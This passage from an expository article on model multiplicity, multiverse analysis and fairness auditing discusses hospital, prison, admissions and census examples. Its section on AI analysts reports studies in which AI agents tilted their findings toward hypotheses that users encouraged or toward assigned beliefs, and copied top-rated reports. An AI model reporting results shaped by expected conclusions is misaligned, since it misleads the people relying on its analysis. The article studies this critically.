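P gets the place if the hospital ranks by predicted cost, and Q gets it if the hospital ranks by predicted chronic conditions. R comes second both times, but gets the place if the hospital ranks by a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight on cost between about 42% and 56%. For linear regression, averaging the predictions is equivalent to training a single model on the average of the recorded targets.

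The researchers applied the method to the semi-synthetic records released after the care-management study, with total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as targets. Each model selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The share of Black patients in this group differed by more than 10 percentage points between models, while the share of each outcome that the group accounted for differed by less than 5. The original study also found that the choice of target had a much larger effect on the first measure than on the second. The researchers then searched for the mix of targets that would select the most Black patients. It put 5% of the weight on total cost, none on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions, so mixing the targets probably added little here to using chronic conditions alone.

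For a single target, ambiguity levelled off at slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. Across the three targets, it was nearly 5%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that decisions can vary considerably more with the choice of target than with the choice among good models for one target.

However, the paper defines these percentages with different denominators. The single-target figures are the share of selected patients who could lose their places. The figure across targets is the share of all patients in the sample whose decision depends on the weights, including those who could gain a place. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, 2% of the selected patients is less than one person, while 5% of all patients is 50 people.

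The conclusion is probably right, and the real difference may be larger than the percentages show. But the figures don't prove it, because the single-target count leaves out everyone who could gain a place. If one person could lose a place, dozens of others might take it under different models.

The disagreement also looks much more serious as a share of the places than as a share of all patients. When the hospital selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights. Almost half of the places could therefore depend on the weights, but those places equal only about 5% of all patients.

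### Disagreement between training runs

A team can get different models without changing any deliberate choice. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by drawing random samples from the training records, with replacement, and training a new model on each. They did not require the models to be within a fixed tolerance of the best one, so these are not strictly sets of good models. If B₁ of B models predict "yes" for a person and B₀ predict "no", the chance that two of them agree is

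1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The researchers call this self-consistency. With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, about 0.70 if they split 83 to 18, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

On the Compas data about reoffending, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests, which means at least 19 of the 101 models predicted differently from the majority for each of them. Nearly a quarter of the people were close to 0.5, so any single model was almost equally likely to predict either outcome for them. The pattern was almost the same across racial groups. On the Adult income data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

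Models from the same procedure could also have very different error rates for the same group, so a gap between groups measured on one or a few models may be a poor measure of the procedure's fairness. Cooper and colleagues found only small gaps on most benchmarks once they accounted for this variation, and they question earlier studies that reported large gaps from a few models.

The amount of disagreement can differ widely between medical imaging tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting values of the final layer. Accuracy within a set varied by up to 16%, yet statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments from the most accurate one in their set. Models that did well on validation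 data often did worse on test data, so picking the model with the best validation result was no better than an arbitrary choice.

The share of images with unstable predictions ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. This standard is strict, because an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 networks gave a different prediction from the rest.

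More accurate models usually disagree less, because models that are all correct give the same answer. Earlier research cited by Lockfisch and colleagues found that two networks disagree at about the same rate as they make errors, if their combined probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. On the breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable images by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall stability hardly changed, but the level of agreement changed for 13.4% of the images. A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore get the same average results but change which patients' results are unreliable.

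Models disagreed less in a study of prisons. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. Their models add up whole-number points for a person's characteristics. The study tested 78 similarly accurate models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The models gave quite different points to the same characteristics, but most of their disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

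Singh and Castillo also proved how low agreement can fall for models of a given accuracy. Agreement is lowest when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. In the training-course example, each of the three models makes two mistakes. If these six mistakes involved six different people, average agreement would be 60%. It is 73% because two of the mistakes are about b and another two are about d.

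The Catalan models overlapped in the same way, and agreement was well above the theoretical minimum, possibly because the team allowed only models in which worse indicators never lower the risk score and kept only those with similarly small gaps between groups. A team that required only accuracy might have found more disagreement.

### When people make the final decision

Disagreement between models matters less if the decision-maker pays little attention to the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university with 19,545 applications. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past records. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for over 70% of applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two,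 chosen at random.

Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the scores were far apart. The officers also considered essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities, and the university never used the score as a cutoff, so the result may not hold where decisions depend more on a score. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, although they made exceptions for young defendants.

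### Averaging and abstaining

The simplest response to disagreement is to average the models or let them vote. In the training-course example, a gets three votes, b and c get two each, and d and e get one each, so a, b and c get the places. Averaging makes the outcome depend less on a single training run and often improves accuracy. But a decision made by 51 votes to 50 is still nearly arbitrary, and a combination of many models is harder to explain to the person affected.

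Averaging models that predict different targets is also less neutral than averaging training runs. Two runs of the same procedure predict the same target, so averaging them mostly removes noise. A hospital that averages a model predicting patients' costs with one predicting their chronic conditions is deciding how much weight to give spending relative to illness, and it has to defend those weights.

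A more cautious option is to predict only when the models largely agree, and to pass everyone else to a human or some other process. Cooper and colleagues set the minimum self-consistency at 0.75. On the Adult data, single random forests misclassified 17% of people. The combined model misclassified 8% of the people it made predictions for, and would have misclassified nearly 40% of those it abstained on.

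On Compas, the same rule would have left almost half of the people without a prediction. The researchers reduced that number by first averaging groups of models and then checking whether the averages agreed, but the error rate on Adult rose from 8% to 14% among people who got a prediction.

The effect on fairness is harder to judge. The gap between men and women in how often the model missed high earners fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points with the strict version, but only to 5.8 with the version that abstained less. These figures exclude the people for whom the model abstained, who were disproportionately men, so some of the improvement may come from leaving difficult cases for someone else to decide.

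Lockfisch and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for hospitals, where doctors would review the scans on which models disagree. This makes sense if the doctors have time and judge those scans better than the models do. For the training course, a reviewer would still have to choose two of b, c, d and e.

### Drawing lots

Randomising can be fairer when a programme has more qualified candidates than places. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a partial lottery on the semi-synthetic hospital data. For 100 places, the hospital would take the 75 patients with the highest scores and draw the other 25 from the next 50, with better odds for higher scores. Patients counted as qualified if they had at least a set number of chronic conditions the following year. In the main comparisons, the share of places that went to qualified patients fell by no more than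 about 2 percentage points. The drop was small because patients near the cutoff have similar chances of being qualified.

Choosing a different good model each time would spread the places less widely. When the researchers always selected the patients with the highest scores, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the good models, depending on how the researchers generated the models. The selections from any two models typically agreed on about 95% of patients.

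Jain and colleagues compare these selections with every selection that would include as many qualified people. For the training course, there are 3 ways to choose two of the three people who would finish and 7 ways to choose one of the others, so 21 selections are as good as the three models' selections. But the organizers can't draw from those 21, because they don't know in advance who would finish. They can only hold a lottery among people whose scores are close, which may still exclude qualified people with low scores.

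Many people also dislike leaving serious decisions to chance. Singh and Castillo raise this objection and propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the good models produces. This follows the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour, and each score still comes from one model that staff can explain. The table compares this rule with RisCanvi and with single models that the team trained without searching for fairness.

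| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single new model (average) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from the good models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lowest-score rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people than a single new model would, but it would miss about 80 more reoffenders. Someone mainly concerned with public safety could reject that tradeoff.

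Part of the rule's accuracy advantage comes from the training data. The team could not yet confirm which people released between 2015 and 2018 would stay out of prison for five years, so it included only the reoffenders from those years. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training records but 29% of the test records, and lowering everyone's score partly corrected for this. The rule also needs flexible capacity.

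### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate, an institution can look for one that treats groups more equally. Suppose applicants a, b, d, f and g belong to one group and c, e, h, i and j to another. Model 2 selects 60% of the first group and none of the second. Model 1 selects 40% of the first and 20% of the second, so switching to it narrows the gap in selection rates from 60 percentage points to 20 without losing accuracy.

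US law gives institutions a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Jain and colleagues explain that a company can defend a model with unequal effects by showing that it serves a business necessity, but may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Some scholars want companies to search for such alternatives before anyone sues. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that the case for this duty depends on how much more disparity a search would remove than choosing arbitrarily from the set of good models would.

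A thorough search can be expensive, so Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest that organisations with few resources start by comparing different families of model instead of tuning the settings of a single one. The lead researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, and demonstrated the approach on US mortgage data from 2021. They warn against choosing a model on fairness scores alone, because the mortgage records reflect past discrimination.

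How much a search achieves can also depend on the data used to judge it. In the Catalan study, the false positive rates of single models trained without a search for fairness differed between groups by an average of 30.1 percentage points on the training data, but by only 2.5 points on the test data. The gap in missed reoffenders on the test data was 5.9 points. The search reduced the larger of the two gaps to about 5 points on the test data, a small improvement because the gaps there were already small.

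In the hospital simulations, searching among good models removed only part of the disparity. Even in the most equal selections Jain and colleagues found, the selected Black patients had 10% to 31% more chronic conditions than the selected White patients, so Black patients still had to be sicker to get a place.

### Is the disagreement unfair?

Cooper and colleagues consider it unfair to decide someone's case with a model when another run of the same procedure could easily have given the opposite answer, and they think doing so undermines the legitimacy of automated decisions. A court can't reasonably tell a defendant that the decision went against her because of how the training records were sampled. Doctors would have the same difficulty explaining a diagnosis that depended on a network's random starting values.

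Jain and colleagues reject the word "arbitrary" for such decisions. They follow the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By definition, a good model serves those purposes about as well as any available alternative.

They still think that relying on one model can be unfair. If every employer uses the same model, the same applicants are rejected every time, whereas different models would give some of them another chance. Jain and colleagues also discuss the view that people with equally strong claims to a scarce good should have an equal chance of getting it. So both sides could support changing how the institution decides, although a court that prohibits arbitrary decisions might care a great deal about which definition is right.

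When places are limited, someone will have grounds to complain whichever model is used. Applicant d can object that Model 2 is just as accurate as Model 1 and would have given her a place, but if the course switches to Model 2, c can make the same objection in favour of Model 1. The institution can still choose between a fixed ranking, a lottery and a closer look at the people near the cutoff. Where places are not limited, as in the prison assessments, it can give everyone the benefit of the doubt, but it then has to justify the added risk to the public.

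A stable decision, one on which all the good models agree, can still be unfair because the models may share a mistake. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard such agreement as a strong justification for a decision, and it does answer the complaint that another good model would have decided differently. But Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their networks consistently misclassified. In the hospital data, Jain and colleagues found that all the good models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. A Black patient whom all those models refused would have good reason to object, even though the decision was stable.

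## Testing every defensible pipeline

An analyst who changes only the target learns the effect of that change in one pipeline. The effect might differ with another cutoff or other input variables. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every combination of defensible choices and studies the spread of the results.

### How the method works

The method comes from psychology, where researchers introduced it after many published findings failed to replicate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to algorithmic fairness. The analyst lists the decisions in the pipeline, including those that nobody treated as decisions, such as taking the logarithm of income because it is common practice. She then lists the defensible options for each decision, and trains and evaluates a model for every combination. Ten decisions with three options each already give 59,049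 pipelines.

The last step is to find which decisions cause the spread. Suppose a hospital must decide how many patients to select and whether to give the model each patient's exact age or a ten-year age band. The table gives an invented equalized odds difference for each of the four pipelines.

| | Exact age | Age band |
|---|---|---|
| Select the top 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Select the top 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

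The four scores have a variance of 0.005. The average score is 0.15 with exact age and 0.25 with age bands. These two averages have a variance of 0.0025, so the age decision explains half of the variance by itself. The average is 0.20 for both cutoffs, so the cutoff explains none by itself. The other half comes from the interaction between the two decisions, because age bands raise the score by 0.20 at one cutoff and have no effect at the other. An analyst who compared only the averages would conclude that the cutoff doesn't matter, although changing it raises the score by 0.10 in one column and lowers it by 0.10 in the other.

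### 61,440 ways to predict insurance coverage

Simson and colleagues used one of the census datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. The task is to predict whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. The team varied nine decisions.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Input variables to leave out | none, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups to leave out of training | none, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
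| Rescale numerical variables | no or yes |
| Age | exact, ten-year bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | exact, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Coding of ordered categories | separate yes-or-no columns or whole numbers |
| Kind of model | logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient boosting |
| Stratify the train-test split | no, by target, by race, or by both |
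| Cutoff | a score of 0.5, or treat the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% as lacking coverage |

Stratifying a split means keeping the proportions of certain groups the same in the training and test records.

Across the 61,440 pipelines, the equalized odds difference between racial groups spanned the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2% and was only weakly correlated with the fairness score (0.19). Many pipelines performed about equally well but had very different fairness scores.

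The method of splitting the records explained 0.375 of the variance in the fairness score. Its interaction with the cutoff explained another 0.313, and the cutoff alone explained 0.081. None of the other 508 decisions and interactions explained more than 0.008. Whether to give the model a person's race had little influence here. The interaction between the splitting method and the cutoff reversed the ranking of the cutoffs. The 10% cutoff gave the least fair models when the team stratified by the target, but the fairest on average when it split the records in any other way.

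The team then kept each model and its predictions fixed and varied only the evaluation. Each evaluation compared either all racial groups separately or White people with everyone else, and either kept or dropped the groups that were missing from training. It tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as US citizens or residents of San Francisco. These choices give 28 evaluations per model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

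### How much of the spread comes from tiny groups?

A gap of 0.9 means a model finds almost nobody in one group and almost everybody in another. Moderately accurate models rarely treat two large groups that differently, so it is worth checking how many people these scores are based on.

The dataset has nine racial groups. The smallest made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. When the team compared the nine groups separately, the fairness score was the largest gap between any two groups, so one tiny group could determine it.

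For example, suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of covered people in every group. Eight groups are large, and their measured rates are close to 70%. The ninth has three covered people in the test records, so its measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In 56% of test sets, that rate will not be 67%, and the fairness score will be at least 0.30 even though the model works equally well for every group. If two groups have one covered person each, there is a 42% chance that the model identifies one and misses the other, which gives the worst possible score of 1.

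This could also explain why the split mattered so much. A random split of a large dataset already has nearly the same proportions in both parts, so stratifying it should barely change the trained model. But it does change which few members of the smallest groups are in the test records. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and found very similar variation and shares for each decision. One unusual split is therefore an unlikely explanation, but any split will leave only a handful of people from the smallest group in the test records, so small groups could have driven the results every time.

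Perfect fairness scores can be misleading too. Some pipelines had an F1 score of 0 (F1 combines precision with the true positive rate), which means they correctly identified no covered person. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has the same true and false positive rates in every group, so its equalized odds difference is 0.

Other research on small groups supports this. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes surveys in which groups such as American Indians and Alaska Natives often make up less than 1% of the sample, and concludes that for groups that small, sampling error will probably outweigh the other bias it studies. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained models to predict people's occupations. With the smallest samples, the models labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, and the gap between men and women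 in true positive rate sometimes changed sign from one sample to the next. The gap in selection rates was steadier because it uses everyone the model labels a surgeon, not only actual surgeons.

Adding groups makes the problem worse. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows in a simulation with equal-sized groups that noise inflates measured disparities more as the number of groups grows. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true differences are the same. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction for one measure, the variance of the groups' rates:

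corrected variance = max(0, observed variance − average squared standard error)

This doesn't fix the largest gap, the measure Simson and colleagues used. It also depends on accurate standard errors, but the usual formula gives zero for a group whose measured rate is 0% or 100%.

Small groups therefore probably account for many of the scores near 1, although the published variance shares can't show how many. An analyst could find out by recalculating the scores without any group that has fewer than, say, 100 positive cases in the test records. This would check the analysis but wouldn't be a way to judge the model, because people in small groups can be treated badly too. Measuring how the model treats them would require more records, perhaps from several years of the survey.

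### Choosing the evaluation after seeing the results

Some differences between evaluations are real, and a dishonest developer can exploit them. In this invented example, all the groups are large and have the same false positive rate.

| | Covered people | Correctly identified | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Group C | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
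| B and C together | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |

The equalized odds difference is 0.30 when the three groups are compared separately. It falls to 0.10 if the developer leaves out group B because it is the smallest, and to 0 if he compares the majority with all minorities combined. He can then truthfully report that the model performs identically for majority and minority applicants, although it misses 40% of the covered people in group B.

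Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. One model they examined, whose scores varied by a typical amount, had an equalized odds difference of 0.638 in the standard evaluation but a perfect 0 in another of the 28 evaluations. A developer can also do this unintentionally if she tries several reasonable evaluations and stops when the result looks acceptable.

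The obvious defence is to choose the evaluation before anyone sees a score. A regulator or customer can also ask for the results of all the evaluations, which takes little extra work because nobody has to retrain the model. The developer still decides which evaluations to include, so an outsider should be able to add others.

Vesely and Andreella (2026) offer a more formal remedy for a related problem. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* tests whether a variable has an effect in each of many regression models. The procedure adjusts the p-values for the number of models tried, taking into account that the models use the same data. A researcher can then choose a model after seeing all the results and still control the risk of a false positive. The procedure covers regression effects in clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same people.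 It doesn't cover fairness scores or establish whether the chosen model makes sense.

### When a grid mixes sound and unsound options

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that the spread of results means little if some of the pipelines are bad. The insurance grid has this problem. Simson and colleagues call leaving minority groups out of training and evaluation highly questionable, but included it because published studies do it. Someone who thinks no competent team would test a model on San Francisco alone could dismiss part of the spread across the 28 evaluations.

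Researchers who estimate causal effects have argued about this for years. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a recent dispute in political science. A critic wrote explicit rules for a justified analysis and applied them to a grid of 92,160 specifications based on one published application. Only 1,152 passed. The original researchers replied that people disagree about which analyses are justified, and that researchers who use a narrow grid can assume away the uncertainty they meant to measure.

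Some of these disagreements are about what causes what, and the data often can't settle them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much joining a union raises a worker's wages. If occupation affects both union membership and wages, she should compare workers in the same occupation. But if joining a union helps people get into better-paid occupations, that comparison removes part of the effect she wants to measure. Running the analysis both ways and pooling the results mixes answers to different questions.

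Okubo proposes drawing each causal account as a diagram and building a separate grid for each, using only the sets of control variables that the diagram permits. The total variance is then exactly the average variance within the grids plus the variance between their averages. For example, if the estimates are 9%, 10% and 11% under one account and 19%, 20% and 21% under the other, about 97% of the variance lies between the accounts. The union premium is then positive and stable under either account, but its size depends on an unanswered question about occupation.

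In real data, the union wage premium was positive and statistically significant under six of seven causal accounts. It could not be estimated under the seventh, because no set of control variables in the data was adequate. The pooled grid made the premium look fragile, because one in five of its estimates was below zero. In a study of job training, estimates in the pooled grid ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700. The negative estimates came from specifications that left out earnings before the programme. Under the accounts in which earlier earnings were a common cause of enrolment and later pay, the regression estimates were close to a gain of $1,000.

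Separate grids don't always strengthen the evidence for a finding. Okubo also re-examined the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and the effect was weak and rarely significant under every account. How the variance is divided also depends on which accounts the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets, so a critic can still object to the choice of accounts.

Okubo's rules apply to causal effects. A prediction model can use any variable that improves its predictions, but if the target is biased, the developer also has to consider causes. In the arrest example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, she should include the neighbourhood if it reflects crime and might need to leave it out if it reflects policing. She could run one grid under each assumption and report both sets of results, which would be more useful to a judge than an average of the two.

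### Ranking the decisions without a second model

Simson and colleagues calculated their variance shares with functional ANOVA. They fitted a random forest to predict a pipeline's fairness score from its nine decisions, then divided up the variance of the forest's predictions. If the forest predicts poorly, the shares can be wrong.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, argue that the forest is unnecessary, because the analyst has already run every pipeline and knows every score. Their method, DECIDE, compares pipelines that differ in only one decision. For decision i, let c be the chosen option, b the choices for all the other decisions, and f(c, b) the result. In the standard version,

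total effect of i = average over b of the variance of f(c, b) across the options c

main effect of i = variance across the options c of the average of f(c, b) over b

In the hospital example, the cutoff has a main effect of zero and a total effect of 0.0025, which is half of the overall variance. The age decision has a total effect of 0.005, which is all of the variance. Total effects can add up to more than 100% of the variance because each one includes the decision's interactions with the others. Dividing the main and total effects by the overall variance gives the Sobol' indices, which engineers use to study how a system's inputs affect its output.

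The researchers built a small test case with three yes-or-no decisions. Changing either of the first two always moves accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other, while changing the third always moves it by 4 points. DECIDE ranked the first two highest. Functional ANOVA, even with interactions included, gave the third a score of 0.63 and the others about 0.36, because its random forest had learned the interaction badly. A simple regression gave the first two no importance at all.

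The difference was smaller in real analyses. The team tested the methods on five existing multiverses, all from social science. Since nobody knows the true importance of real decisions, it measured how closely each method's ranking matched its original when one decision was fixed. On the hurricane data, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for total effects from DECIDE, 0.85 for those from functional ANOVA and 0.69 for regression. The insurance grid was not among the five, so it is unknown whether the shares of 0.375 and 0.313 would change much. The more important lesson from the hurricane data may be to look at total effects. The decision whether to take the logarithm of storm damage ranked third of seven by total effect but last by main effect, so it mattered almost entirely in combination with other decisions.

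DECIDE can also rank decisions by the most damage they could do. In a simulated grid of 4,096 pipelines, one of twelve decisions was harmless unless six others were all set a certain way. It then cut accuracy by 30 points, which happened in 32 pipelines. This decision ranked last by average effect and first by worst case. A hospital that will use only one pipeline has good reason to care about the worst case. But with fairness scores, the worst case may come from two or three people in a tiny group, so the analyst should check group sizes first.

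### Running only part of the grid

DECIDE takes less than a second to calculate the importance scores, even for a grid of 40,966 results. Most of the computing time goes into training the models. To test whether a random sample of pipelines would be enough, Simson and colleagues repeated their variance calculation on parts of the full results.

| Share of the grid | Correlation with the full shares | Rank correlation |
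|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.996 | 0.53 |
| 20% | at least 0.999 | 0.94 |

A 1% sample, about 614 pipelines, was enough to identify the few decisions that mattered most. It ranked the minor decisions poorly, but this is a small problem if they hardly affect the result.

The sample has to be random. Software that searches for the best settings increasingly tries pipelines similar to those that have done well, so its results don't represent the whole grid. Even a random sample can miss rare failures if it is small. A random 1% of the simulated grid with 32 disastrous pipelines would include none of them about 72% of the time.

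DECIDE compares pipelines that differ in a single decision, so a small random sample is not enough. In the insurance grid, every pipeline has 23 such neighbours, but in a 1% random sample, only about a fifth of the sampled pipelines would have even one neighbour in the sample. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest choosing the sample so that it contains these comparisons, but leave this to future work. A team with little computing power could start with the 28 evaluations, which require only one trained model.

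### Rounding errors in a fairness audit

A grid covers only the decisions someone thought to list, and few teams would list the arithmetic their computer uses. Computers round numbers, and how they round depends on the chip and software settings. If a lender's cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's score is 0.5001, a rounding error of −0.0002 turns an approval into a refusal.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this happens. They predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission, keeping the models, records, cutoffs and audit code fixed. The models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters.

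With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions as with the more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A faster setting called TF32, which rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 of these changes occurred on both chips, so for a few people the outcome depended on which chip the institution used. None of the audits' planned pass-or-fail verdicts changed. One verdict did change in an additional analysis with survey weights, where a gap of 0.04999 rose to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other, above the limit of 0.05.

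Companies often save money by running a model with much less precise numbers, and this had larger effects. The larger language model classified 45% of people as employed with 32-bit arithmetic and 54% with an 8-bit format called FP8. In the audit by sex, the 32-bit version failed and the 8-bit version passed:

| | 32-bit | 8-bit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.0567 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |
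| Equalized odds difference | 0.0515 | 0.0394 | 0.05 |

This doesn't mean that FP8 made the model fairer. When Zhang and Chu had both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version also failed on selection rates. The change in the equalized odds difference was small enough to be due to chance. At the original cutoffs, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed was so close to its limit that a different sample of people could have changed it too. For most audits, sampling error is therefore the bigger worry. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors state the groups, tests, and permitted hardware and number formats in advance, and report how the verdict varies across them separately from the sampling error. An auditor should at least test the version of the model that the company runs.

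### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Listing the options takes expertise and time, and an analyst may overlook choices she would never make herself. In 2026, several teams gave the same data and question to many AI agents, each of which wrote and ran its own analysis code. These studies tested hypotheses instead of training prediction models, but the agents faced many of the same choices.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trends in the US stock market. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. This is a choice of target, like the choice between a patient's bills and their chronic conditions. For market efficiency, the most influential choice explained only 17%. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the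 five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mostly because they copied those reports. Agreement among AI analysts can therefore be poor evidence that they are right.

The way a user describes the task can also influence the answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), four language models completed 4,946 analyses of three datasets, and 67% passed an AI check for validity. Agents openly encouraged to hunt for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. The validity check narrowed this gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

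In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Although all the agents were asked to analyse the data rigorously, they tended to report results that matched their beliefs. The effect was probably stronger here partly because each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents searched, and diverged further when they picked a model. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 approved 78% of them. But the experts often disagreed with one another, so their approval is only moderate evidence that the analyses were sound.

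Each of these analyses cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. At that price, a company could have agents try hundreds of evaluations of its model and publish the most flattering one, and a reviewer who saw only that one might find nothing wrong. An outside auditor can use the same agents to build the full grid. Gao and Xiao designed a system for this in which one agent lists the options and another rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, which makes it harder to drop options because of their results. They applied it to ten published management studies for tens of dollars each. In three of them, the agent rejected the option behind the study's headline result, and a human expert would have to decide whether the agent or the original researchers had the better argument. The agents in their stock-market experiment tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so an auditor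 shouldn't assume that the list of options is complete.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting where a published result falls among the results that other reasonable analyses would have produced. Their m-value, estimated from many agents' analyses, is the probability that an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. Fairness scores could come with a similar figure. Suppose a company reports an equalized odds difference of 0.05, and only one of 28 reasonable evaluations gives a value that low. The figure would be about 4%, and a regulator should ask why the company chose that evaluation.

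## Methods for matching the formulation to the goal

A multiverse analysis can show how much the results depend on the target, but it can't show which target comes closest to the goal. That takes evidence about what each target measures. A team can collect and use such evidence in seven steps:

1. Name the decision and the construct.
2. List the candidate targets.
3. Test how well each candidate measures the construct.
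4. Draw what causes the recorded outcome.
5. Compare who each candidate would select.
6. Fix the evaluation before seeing any results.
7. Check outcomes after deployment.

Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Naming the decision and listing targets

The hospital in the earlier examples can state its decision in one sentence: every January, it offers 41 of 200 candidates a year of extra nursing care, and the other 159 get ordinary care. It can then define the construct in a second sentence, as how much care a patient will need over the year if they stay out of the programme.

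A nurse might object that a patient waiting for a hip replacement needs a lot of care but would benefit little from extra nursing. She would rank patients by how much the programme would help them, which is a different construct and requires different data. It is best to discuss this disagreement before anyone looks at the data. At the car-loan company that Passi and Barocas followed, the team soon defined a good lead based on the records available.

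Suppose the hospital settles on need, and its staff list four candidate targets: total cost next year, emergency visits, active chronic conditions, and readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) raise doubts about readmission in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. The first question in their checklist, which covers six sources of bias, is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. They applied the checklist to four common readmission models and had concerns about the target of every one, because readmission depends not only on illness but also on insurance, willingness to seek care and the resources of nearby hospitals. They also found no validation study that compared how these models perform for Black and White patients.

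A checklist like this organises expert judgement but doesn't measure how biased a model is. It still gives the hospital enough reason to drop readmission, which is also undefined for patients who were never admitted.

### Seven tests of a target

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) divides construct validity into seven parts. The table pairs each part with a test the hospital could run.

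| Kind of validity | Question | Test at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the target look plausible? | Ask the programme's nurses whether patients with high values are the ones they would expect to need care |
| Content | Does it cover every relevant part of the construct? | List the kinds of need, such as pain and mental illness, and look for any that leave no trace in the target |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Correlate it with physicians' ratings of need |
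| Discriminant | Does it also capture something else? | Among patients with the same rating, check whether it varies with distance from a clinic |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Check whether patients with high values more often lose the ability to live at home |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Check whether it rises after a diagnosis of heart failure |
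| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Run a trial period and record who gains and who loses |

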